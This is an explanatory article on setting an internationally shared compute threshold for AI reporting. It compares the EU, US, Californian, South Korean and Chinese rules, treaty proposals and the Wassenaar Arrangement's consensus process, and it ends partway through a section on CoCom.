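# Agreeing a shared compute threshold for AI reporting among states with divergent interests

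## What is a compute threshold for AI reporting?

A compute threshold for AI reporting is a specific number of arithmetic operations set by a law or an agreement. A developer that uses more operations than that to train an AI model must report it to an authority. The idea entered law in October 2023, when a US executive order required reports from developers of the largest models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its own threshold, and other jurisdictions have since legislated too. No known international agreement sets one.

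### Operations and speed

To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of data through it and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. The chips do this almost entirely by adding and multiplying. Each addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations used in training. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a one followed by 26 zeros.

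FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which at 312 trillion FLOP/s performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

A rule can use either quantity, and the choice changes what it covers. The revoked US order had a separate test for computing clusters, which Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives as 10^20 operations per second and a minimum networking speed. A company could meet that test by owning the machines, even if it never trained a model on them.

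### What crossing the number triggers

A compute threshold determines only which developers a rule covers. Under a reporting threshold, a developer must declare the training but may then continue, so the authority gains information but no veto. Under a licensing threshold, the developer must wait for permission. A prohibition bars all training above the threshold, apart from any exceptions the rule names.

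Some proposals add duties as compute increases. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a 2024 US legislative proposal that would require registration and benchmark tests at lower levels of compute, and a safety plan and a permit at higher ones. Other proposals would add a ceiling above which only certain bodies, such as a multinational safety consortium, could work. Ansari cites a scheme to build such a ceiling into chips, which would stop after a preset amount of computation.

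A developer whose model crosses the EU's compute threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. A state that agreed to the same threshold only for reporting would therefore be agreeing to much less than the EU requires of developers in its own market.

Heim and Koessler suggest that cruder measures should trigger duties that are less burdensome and easier to reverse, and that stricter duties should have higher thresholds. By this rule of thumb, a count of operations is much better suited to triggering a reporting duty than a ban.

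### Counting from the model

A developer can calculate training compute from the design of the model and the amount of data. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To process one token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter it uses, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Engineers call this the forward pass. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. Together they come to 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so that

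training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, applies this formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens and gets 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts, but this omission is usually small. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) tested the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

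For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should count only the active parameters, because the model uses only a few of its many subnetworks for each token. A hypothetical model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. Counting all 600 billion parameters would give 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, fifteen times as much, and wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

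### Counting from the hardware

The other method starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for the results of earlier steps, and Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, performs about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The total would be about 1.6 × 10^26 at 20% utilisation and 4.7 × 10^26 at 60%. An estimate based only on how many chips a company owns and how long it ran them is therefore uncertain by a factor of three. The number format also matters, because the same chip runs about twice as fast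 with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

The hardware method counts all computation on the developer's own chips, including unusual training techniques that the model-based formula misses. However, it cannot separate work that counts under a legal definition from work that doesn't, and it misses computation that the developer buys from another company through an online interface. The model-based method depends on the developer disclosing the model's design truthfully. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both figures, since a large gap between them would be a reason to ask questions.

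The European Commission lets developers estimate compute by any method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. This allowance is sensible because a company may have to produce the figure before training ends. However, it means a developer could in good faith report a figure below the threshold when the true figure was above it, such as 9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.17 × 10^25.

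### Which operations belong in the total

Experts disagree more about what to count than about how to count it. Developers usually begin with pre-training, a long run on a very large dataset, and continue with post-training, which includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, where the model improves by trial and reward. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance measured pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, or 14% in the largest case they knew of for a big model. They also argue that other companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and that a new count each time would be a heavy burden. The percentages are from 2024, before reasoning models made reinforcement learning a much bigger part of training, so that part of the argument is now weaker.

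The AI Act follows the broader view and counts computation that enhances a model's capabilities before deployment. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this includes post-training and the generation of synthetic data (model-written training material), unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities are passed on to a smaller one (distillation). Erben and colleagues take a middle position. They would count all computation that directly changes the final model's parameters, including post-training. Their principle excludes synthetic data generation, though they concede that the Act's recitals list it.

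### Why regulators chose compute

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that it can apply before training starts. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before the model exists, but a developer about to commit tens of thousands of chips for months has already worked out how much computation the training will need.

Compute also tracks the cost of training, so a high enough threshold spares universities and small firms without a list of exemptions. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, using what they call an optimistic rental price for chips and leaving out staff and earlier experiments. Ansari describes compute as detectable, because training uses a lot of power; excludable, because a government can restrict access to the chips; and quantifiable. A cloud company can confirm how many chip-hours a customer used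 without seeing the customer's data or design, but it is harder to test what a model can do while keeping those private.

A compute threshold is useful only if compute is related to capability. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and the size of its prediction errors. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens 2026) attributes 80–90% of the differences in frontier models' performance on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, to training compute. Frontier compute grew about 5,000-fold over the period studied, so it would be surprising if compute did not explain most of the differences. A threshold, however, has to separate models that are much closer together in compute. Among smaller models, the same study found that some developers were up to 61 times more compute-efficient than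 others, a wider spread than the tenfold gap between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

### What the critics object to

Most objections to a compute threshold rest on the fact that the same number of operations can produce models of different capability. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less computation each year. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which makes the general case for using compute as a policy tool, warns that hardware and software progress will make many compute-based measures less effective. Post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, according to estimates in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Distillation gives a small model much of the ability of a large one, but the EU's count for the small model excludes the compute used to train the large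 one.

Specialised models are a separate difficulty because they can need so little training compute that no practical threshold would cover them. The same article describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours when researchers set it to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones.

The objection that has gained the most ground is that developers can get better results without further training by using more inference, the computation a model uses when it answers a request. They can let a model reason for longer, or have it produce many answers and keep the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 in one that uses more compute at inference, though he offers these figures as an illustration, not a measurement.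 *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) accepts that the effect threatens the whole approach, but notes that a model of GPT-4's level might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times the usual inference compute. Adding inference to the threshold would be awkward in any case, because the total would depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself.

Ansari calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". This is hard to reconcile with the figure from Mertens, although the two are partly about different things. MMLU-Pro scores answers to exam-style questions, while Ansari is referring to models that reason at length and agents that use tools.

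Defenders of thresholds concede much of this. Compute correlates only loosely with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They argue that a threshold should serve as a first filter, picking out models for closer examination and leaving the judgement about danger to later tests. They compare it to the EU's rule that online platforms with 45 million monthly users must assess the risks they create, which doesn't assume that a platform becomes dangerous at exactly that number. The Commission also calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as quoted in a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Even Ansari would keep thresholds as a pre-screen.

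If the threshold is only a filter, catching harmless models is a minor problem, because their developers just have some extra paperwork. Missing dangerous models below the line is more serious, because nobody reports them. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate individual models regardless of their compute, but that requires an authority that can single out a company's model, a power rival states would not readily grant one another. A fixed threshold also catches more models as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, which may be too many for an understaffed office to review.

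### What a report could contain, and who would receive it

A minimal report would name the developer and state that a training run has passed the threshold. The rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to carry out the executive order also covered current and planned training, the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and the measures taken to meet safety objectives. Erben and colleagues suggest including technical details that would let the recipient recalculate the training compute: the length of the training run, the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation and the model's basic design.

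They also propose reporting in stages, with a first notice three to four weeks before training begins, a fuller account when it ends and another once the model is final. The AI Act requires developers to give notice within two weeks of learning that they will cross the threshold. An early notice gives the authority time to prepare but little information about risk, since there is no trained model to examine.

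Under domestic rules, developers report to a public body such as the Commerce Department or the European Commission. Under an international arrangement, they could report to their own governments, which would pass on all or part of the information to the other governments, or to a common secretariat. Ansari mentions a proposal for an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and such an agency could act as the secretariat. The choice of recipient affects what a state will let its companies report. The number and type of chips in a cluster are routine details for a company's own regulator, but a rival government could use them to estimate the country's industrial strength.

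States would also have to agree on how to count training compute, because current definitions differ enough to change whether a model must be reported. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training, 1 × 10^25 on post-training and 2 × 10^25 on generating private synthetic data, and two states have agreed to a reporting threshold of 10^26. A state that follows the Commission's method counts all three, gets 1.1 × 10^26 and expects a report, while a state that counts only pre-training gets 8 × 10^25 and expects none. Each could accuse the other of bad faith, even though each had applied the threshold correctly under its own definition. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that no agreed standard for measuring training compute exists. States that compete in AI would have to agree on one along with the threshold, and every choice in it, from how to treat synthetic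 data to how to treat distillation, would expose some countries' developers to reporting more than others'.

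## Which numbers do governments and treaty proposals use now?

The main compute thresholds now in force are 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in California and South Korea. Treaty drafters have proposed numbers from 10^21 to 10^27, a millionfold range. The numbers vary partly because the drafters disagree about how much computation is dangerous, and partly because the thresholds have different purposes. Some trigger a report, some a licence and some a ban, and one of the EU's numbers is used only to help decide whether a model is general-purpose.

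### The EU's threshold for systemic risk

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. This classifies the model as one "with systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties, starting with notifying the Commission.

The number has not changed since 2024. The European Commission's *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25, although the Commission can amend it. A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect that day and postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, the Commission's power to fine began a year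 later, and developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The notification can be short. In its guidelines, the European Commission asks developers to give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and to describe how they reached it. Developers should make the estimate before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep tracking the total, because later training of the same model counts too.

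A developer can also contest the classification by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission's view is that a model with safeguards still poses the risk. The Commission compares the model with the best models at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds 10^25. A developer just above the threshold should therefore find the argument easier to make each year as the leading models improve, even if the threshold stays the same.

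The Act applies to developers anywhere in the world, but only if they place a model on the EU market. The Commission counts a model that a company uses internally as placed on the market if that use is essential to a service the company sells or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model kept purely for the company's own research could fall outside the Act. The Act also excludes AI systems for exclusively military use.

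### The EU's lower number and the rule for modified models

The guidelines add a second number, 10^23 FLOP. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more compute than that and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer must then keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Passing 10^23 doesn't by itself require the developer to notify the Commission, so it is not a reporting threshold in the sense used here.

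The number is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech or only play chess, while a smaller model with unusually wide abilities could be.

The Commission derived 10^23 from the size of existing models. A recital of the Act suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, are general enough to count. The Commission therefore estimated the compute of eight models, most of them with between one and four billion parameters, and got figures from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. It had proposed 10^22 in its consultation draft, but raised the number because the examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profit groups, which it did not think the law should cover.

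A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model generally becomes responsible for the result if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, stresses that this test applies only to other companies. A model that its original developer trains further still counts as the same model.

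Because the test is relative, even a very large modification to a large model can fall below it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25. Another company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it, which is more than the threshold for systemic risk, and remain below the one-third line. The Commission accepts that few modifications meet the test today and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

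### The revoked US order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set its main threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. The lower threshold partly addressed the problem of specialised models.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the federal government about current and planned training, who held the model's parameters and how they protected them, and red-teaming results. The duty covered even companies that only intended to develop such a model, and it applied whether or not they sold it. In this respect the order was closer than the EU's law to what an international reporting agreement would need, because a state worried about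 a rival's AI would want to know about models the rival never sells.

The Commerce Department's proposed rule would have implemented these demands through quarterly reports to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs US export controls. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Since then the federal government has had no compute threshold that obliges developers to report, and individual US states have set the country's thresholds instead.

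### California, New York and Illinois

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would also have set its threshold at 10^26 operations (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). The governor vetoed it in 2024 but signed its successor, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Everyone who trains such a model must publish a transparency report when they release it and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including that of affiliated companies, must also publish a safety framework and send the office regular summaries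 of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of more than $100 million. The governor negotiated amendments that replaced the cost test with California's revenue test of $500 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees developers, who must report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois' SB 315 also combines a compute threshold with a revenue test.

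The revenue test protects small companies, but it would be hard to use in an international agreement. A government laboratory or state-funded project may have no revenue, however much computation it uses. A new company with billions from investors but few customers would also avoid the heavier duties for a time.

California does not require a developer to announce a training run before it starts. The state learns of a model from the report the developer publishes when releasing it, or earlier if there is an incident or a relevant risk assessment.

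### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It imposes safety duties on AI systems whose training compute is above a threshold, which a presidential decree sets at 10^26 FLOP. The duties apply only if the system also meets conditions about how advanced the technology is and how serious its effects could be. A company whose system qualifies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

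China's binding rules contain no compute threshold. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and development that stays out of public use. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. A small model behind a popular chatbot must therefore meet these requirements, while a very large model used only in a company's laboratory need not. China could agree to a compute threshold, but it would have to create a new duty, whereas the EU could adapt an existing one.

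| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Who receives reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notification and systemic-risk duties | European Commission | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU guidelines | 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, images or video | Documentation, copyright policy, public data summary | Commission's AI Office, on request | In use; not legally binding |
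| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological sequence data | Reports on training, security and red-teaming | Federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency and incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Safety framework and incident reports | State authorities | Takes effect January 2027 |
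| South Korea's decree | 10^26 FLOP, plus other conditions | Risk management and submission of results | Ministry of Science and ICT | In force since January 2026; grace period for fines |
| China's Interim Measures | None | Assessment and filing for certain public services | Cyberspace Administration | In force since August 2023 |

### The numbers in treaty proposals

Scholefield and colleagues found that thresholds in early treaty proposals were generally lower than those in legislation. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a global compute cap at 10^21 FLOP. Robert Trager and colleagues suggested 10^24 for an international certification system, and the campaign group PauseAI chose 10^25, along with tests based on parameter count and expected capabilities. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would reserve training above 10^23 for a joint international laboratory and prohibit it for everyone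 above 2.5 × 10^25.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four later proposals with more detailed rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a plan for a coalition led by the United States and China, has the lowest thresholds. Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require a license for training from 10^25 and allow it up to 10^27. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would set a single threshold at 10^25 and ban training above it.

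| Proposal | Oversight begins | Ban begins | Limits on hardware speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP (approval and monitoring) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | Monitoring of clusters above 16 H100 chips |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^27 FLOP | Licence from 10^17 FLOP/s; ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^27 FLOP | Licence from 10^18 FLOP/s; ban above 10^20 |
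| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 FLOP | None given |

Miotti and Aguirre both propose a limit of 10^27 FLOP on total compute, but Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher. Miotti's maximum speed is 10^19 FLOP/s, equal to about 10,000 H100s. A cluster of that size would have to run at its theoretical peak for more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so his speed limit would stop nearly everyone long before the limit on total compute did. At Aguirre's maximum of 10^20 FLOP/s, a cluster could reach the same total in about four months at peak speed, or somewhat under ten months at 40% utilisation.

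Under the lower thresholds in these proposals, states would have to do much more than report. *Article IV* of the draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets rules for training and uses the same numbers as Scher and colleagues. Before any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a state would have to send the treaty's agency all the training code and an estimate of the compute, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The run would be approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days, but the agency could extend that period repeatedly and could pause a run that showed worrying results. It would keep the information from other governments unless it found a violation. This confidentiality could also be useful in an agreement that only required reporting, since a state could report without informing its rivals.

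### Why MIRI's governance team chose 10^22 and 10^24

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They explain their reasoning about thresholds in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. They aim to let the world keep the most capable AI it can have without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe. Setting a threshold too low would waste a great deal of value, while setting it too high could be disastrous.

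Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. Scaling laws can forecast a model's prediction errors, but researchers have no reliable way to infer from these whether the model could, for example, conduct AI research. The laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, which they don't. MIRI's team adds that current models may already be close to having some dangerous abilities, since companies have begun to say they can't rule out that their models would help a novice make biological or chemical weapons. The team concludes that the limit should be well below the compute used for today's leading models, even though it does not think those models are dangerous in the relevant sense.

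The team also allows for delay, because it expects a treaty to take one or two years to come into effect. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP two years from now would match one that needs 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. The team thinks the recent rate is even faster.

The MIRI team wanted its lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, to leave hobbyists and ordinary computing outside the rules. It estimates that 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, which would put 10^22 at around ten thousand. Most hobbyists could not afford that, but a university department could. The Commission raised its own threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 to exclude university research on that scale. Under the MIRI threshold, the same researchers would have to wait for an international agency's approval.

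Higher thresholds would be easier to monitor, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is far more conspicuous than one of 10^24 on 1,000. The team gave this little weight. It calculates that 16 H100s, the largest cluster allowed outside monitored sites, would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, they would reach 10^22 in about a week and the post-training limit of 10^23 in 73 days, so the agency would depend on honest declarations for many of the smaller runs.

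MIRI's team says it is gambling that 10^24 FLOP is too little to build superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the treaty begins. The treaty would therefore restrict research into better algorithms, and monitors would check that approved runs used only methods from before it took effect. Without those restrictions, better algorithms would make the 10^24 threshold riskier every year. Governments that wanted only a reporting threshold would be unlikely to accept limits on research, so MIRI's argument gives them little reason to adopt its numbers.

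### Which models the numbers catch

Most leading developers no longer publish their training compute, so comparisons depend on estimates. Scher and colleagues cite about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Training either model would be illegal under their proposed treaty, though both are below the EU's presumption threshold. Neither model's total compute would require a licence under Miotti's or Aguirre's plan.

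Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* says that Llama 3.1 405B is clearly above 10^25 FLOP and that Austria's regulator RTR agrees. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training compute, puts OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 at about 2 × 10^25. Both models exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 but not the 10^26 threshold used by California, New York and South Korea. Al Ramiah's ban would have prohibited both.

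Fewer models have public estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26, half of the 10^27 at which Miotti and Aguirre would begin their bans.

There appears to be no reliable public estimate of the compute used to train the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released in 2026. It may well exceed 10^26 operations for each model, since 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would pass that total in about a month. But the number of chips a company has doesn't show how much chip time went into any one model. Outsiders can estimate the compute for an open model if its developer publishes enough about it. For closed models, governments know only what developers tell them, which is itself an argument for a reporting duty.

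### Why the numbers differ

The White House issued its order in October 2023, and EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act that December. GPT-4, then among the strongest models on the market, was trained with an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations. The White House set its threshold above that figure and would have received reports mainly on the next generation of models. The EU set its threshold below it so that its duties would apply to the kind of model people were already using. The tenfold gap between the thresholds reflects a choice about whether to cover existing products more than a disagreement about the technology.

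Later legislators mostly copied the 10^26 threshold, even though it had become easier to reach. Almost no developer had passed it in 2023, but Grok 4 and probably several of its competitors now exceed it. California, New York and South Korea therefore have rules that apply to models already in use, much as the EU's did in 2023, without having lowered the threshold.

The treaty proposals set different thresholds mostly because they have different purposes. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress, so they set the ban below current models but let people keep using existing ones. Miotti and Aguirre would let licensed developers train larger models than any with a public compute estimate, and would ban only even larger ones. Miotti's own thresholds changed with their purpose. He proposed 10^21 in 2023 for a general cap, and 10^25 and 10^27 in the later plan, which relies heavily on licensing.

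The numbers also measure different totals. The EU includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data only for its 10^25 FLOP threshold. For its 10^23 threshold, it counts only the operations that directly changed the model's parameters. SB 53 counts the original training and the developer's later modifications but doesn't mention synthetic data. The draft Article IV applies its limits to each run, so a developer could, with the agency's approval, give an existing model two rounds of post-training at 9 × 10^22 FLOP each and stay within the 10^23 limit, despite using 1.8 × 10^23 in total.

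## How do states agree a control list by consensus?

Governments that want to restrict the same exports have to agree on a list of goods and define each one in technical terms. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement do this for conventional arms and for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The 42 members include the United States, Russia, India and nearly all EU countries, but not China. Any member can block a change to the lists by objecting. A compute threshold would apply to what developers do at home rather than to exports, but negotiators would similarly need a measurable quantity and a number that governments with different interests can all accept.

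The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding rules are the Initial Elements of 1996, reprinted in its *Basic Documents* (2015). Members agree to control everything on a Munitions List and a Dual-Use List. The rules are not a treaty, and each government applies them through its own law and at its own discretion.

### A national proposal

Only a member state can submit a proposal to change the list. Companies often ask for an item to be removed because their foreign competitors can sell it without a licence, while defence ministries more often want something added. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) describes a standard proposal form with 13 sections, including the current and proposed wording, a technical justification, whether non-members sell the item, and a suggested date for reviewing the change.

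In 2007, one state proposed controlling fibre lasers. It argued that these lasers had become so light, small and efficient that a soldier could carry a battery-powered one to dazzle an enemy, and that they could endanger the naked eye at hundreds of metres or more. To control them, members needed technical parameters that an exporter or customs officer could check against a product's data sheet.

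Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's selection criteria, a dual-use item must be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities. Members also consider whether buyers can get the item from countries outside the Arrangement, whether governments can effectively control its export, whether members can define it clearly and objectively, and whether another regime already covers it. They apply the same criteria when removing items. In December 2025 they removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems from the list because they no longer considered them militarily significant, according to the Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

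The drafting guidelines favour parameters that industry already uses and discourage definitions that depend on how the buyer will use the item. Evans doubts that any definition is truly objective, because the experts who negotiate it also consider their own countries' security and exporters.

A count of training operations would fit these guidelines fairly well. Developers already calculate it, and it doesn't depend on what a model is for, though states would first have to agree which operations to count. Foreign availability would be a bigger problem, because China's developers are outside the Arrangement. Members wouldn't lose sales to Chinese competitors under a reporting duty, as they might under an export ban, but they would learn nothing from it about Chinese models.

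### The Experts Group, the General Working Group and the Plenary

The proposing state usually uploads its text to a secure system in early March. The Experts Group, officials and technical specialists from the member states, then discusses it in two formal sessions of about two weeks each and in informal meetings over the summer. Evans found that the United States, Britain and Russia typically sent ten or more people, while Latvia, Luxembourg and Malta rarely sent anyone. Company specialists can attend only as part of a national delegation, and they must represent that state's interests.

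The group handles about 60 proposals in an average year. It agrees on some quickly and sends harder ones to technical working groups, where other members may offer counter-proposals. A poll at the end of the first session records each state's position on each proposal. Delegations spend the summer looking for parameters and values that everyone can accept, often in bilateral talks. In the autumn the group either reaches a conditional agreement and sends the text to the Plenary, or decides whether to drop the proposal or try again the next year. By an unwritten rule, a proposal can remain under discussion for only three years before its sponsor must withdraw and reformulate it.

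The General Working Group deals with policy and does not amend the lists itself. It prepares guidance on how to apply them, which can take years. In 2001 it produced one paragraph stating that transferring controlled technology carries a risk whatever the medium, but it did not add guidance on how states should control such transfers, which ran to two pages, until 2006.

The Plenary makes the formal decision at a two-day meeting each December, where it also settles the budget and all other business. Most of the delegates have not taken part in the technical talks. A state that can't approve a change has to make a political statement explaining why, so the experts try to resolve political objections before the meeting. They don't always succeed, and a well-drafted technical proposal can fail because of an unrelated dispute. Evans notes that several states have vetoed every list change in a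 given year to make a wider political point.

### Enactment in each country

The Plenary's decision changes the Arrangement's list but does not change any member's national law. Countries that use the Wassenaar lists directly can apply a change at once, while those that must translate it into another language or list structure can take almost a year. The process from proposal to national enactment takes at least a year and often much longer. On the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page, the secretariat warns exporters that the date a change takes effect may vary between members.

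The UK government's *UK Export Control List 2025* (2025) marks an entry with W if it comes from Wassenaar, and with other letters if it comes from one of the regimes for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological goods.

Members disagree about the status of the Dual-Use List. According to a footnote to the Initial Elements, Russia and Ukraine view it as a reference list, meant to help them select goods for control. France had a similar reservation until 2009, when the Plenary removed its name from the footnote at France's request. A state can therefore join a consensus on the wording of an entry while disagreeing with other members about how far the entry commits it.

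### Sensitive items and the reports members exchange

The Dual-Use List has two annexes for items that need closer attention. The Sensitive List contains key elements of advanced conventional military capabilities, and the Very Sensitive List is a subset of it that covers the most advanced capabilities. Members call the remaining items the Basic List. They must tell one another about licences for exports to non-members, and give more detail for items on the annexes.

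| List | Refused licences | Approved licences or exports |
|---|---|---|
| Basic List | Totals, twice a year | No regular report |
| Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists | Each refusal, preferably within 30 days and at most 60 | Totals, twice a year |

The suggested contents of a report on a refused export of an item in the annexes include the buyer's name and address, the stated use and the reason for refusing. Reports on approved exports include only the two countries, the list number, a short description and the number of units. Members therefore disclose more about suspicious customers than about their own companies' business. They also treat everything they exchange as confidential diplomatic communication.

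If one member refuses to license the sale of a sensitive item and another approves essentially the same deal within three years, the second must notify all the other members within 60 days. The others therefore learn that the refusal was undercut, but the sale can still go ahead.

These notices are the closest thing in the Arrangement to a compute report, but governments send them about exports. A compute report would cover work inside a member's own borders, where secrecy matters more.

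### Why Wassenaar gave up CoCom's veto over exports

Under CoCom, the Western committee that controlled exports to Communist states during the Cold War, one member could stop another's sale. If a French company wanted to sell a controlled computer to China, it needed approval from CoCom as well as from the French government. Licensing officials met every week in Paris to decide such cases. The secretariat worked out of the US embassy there.

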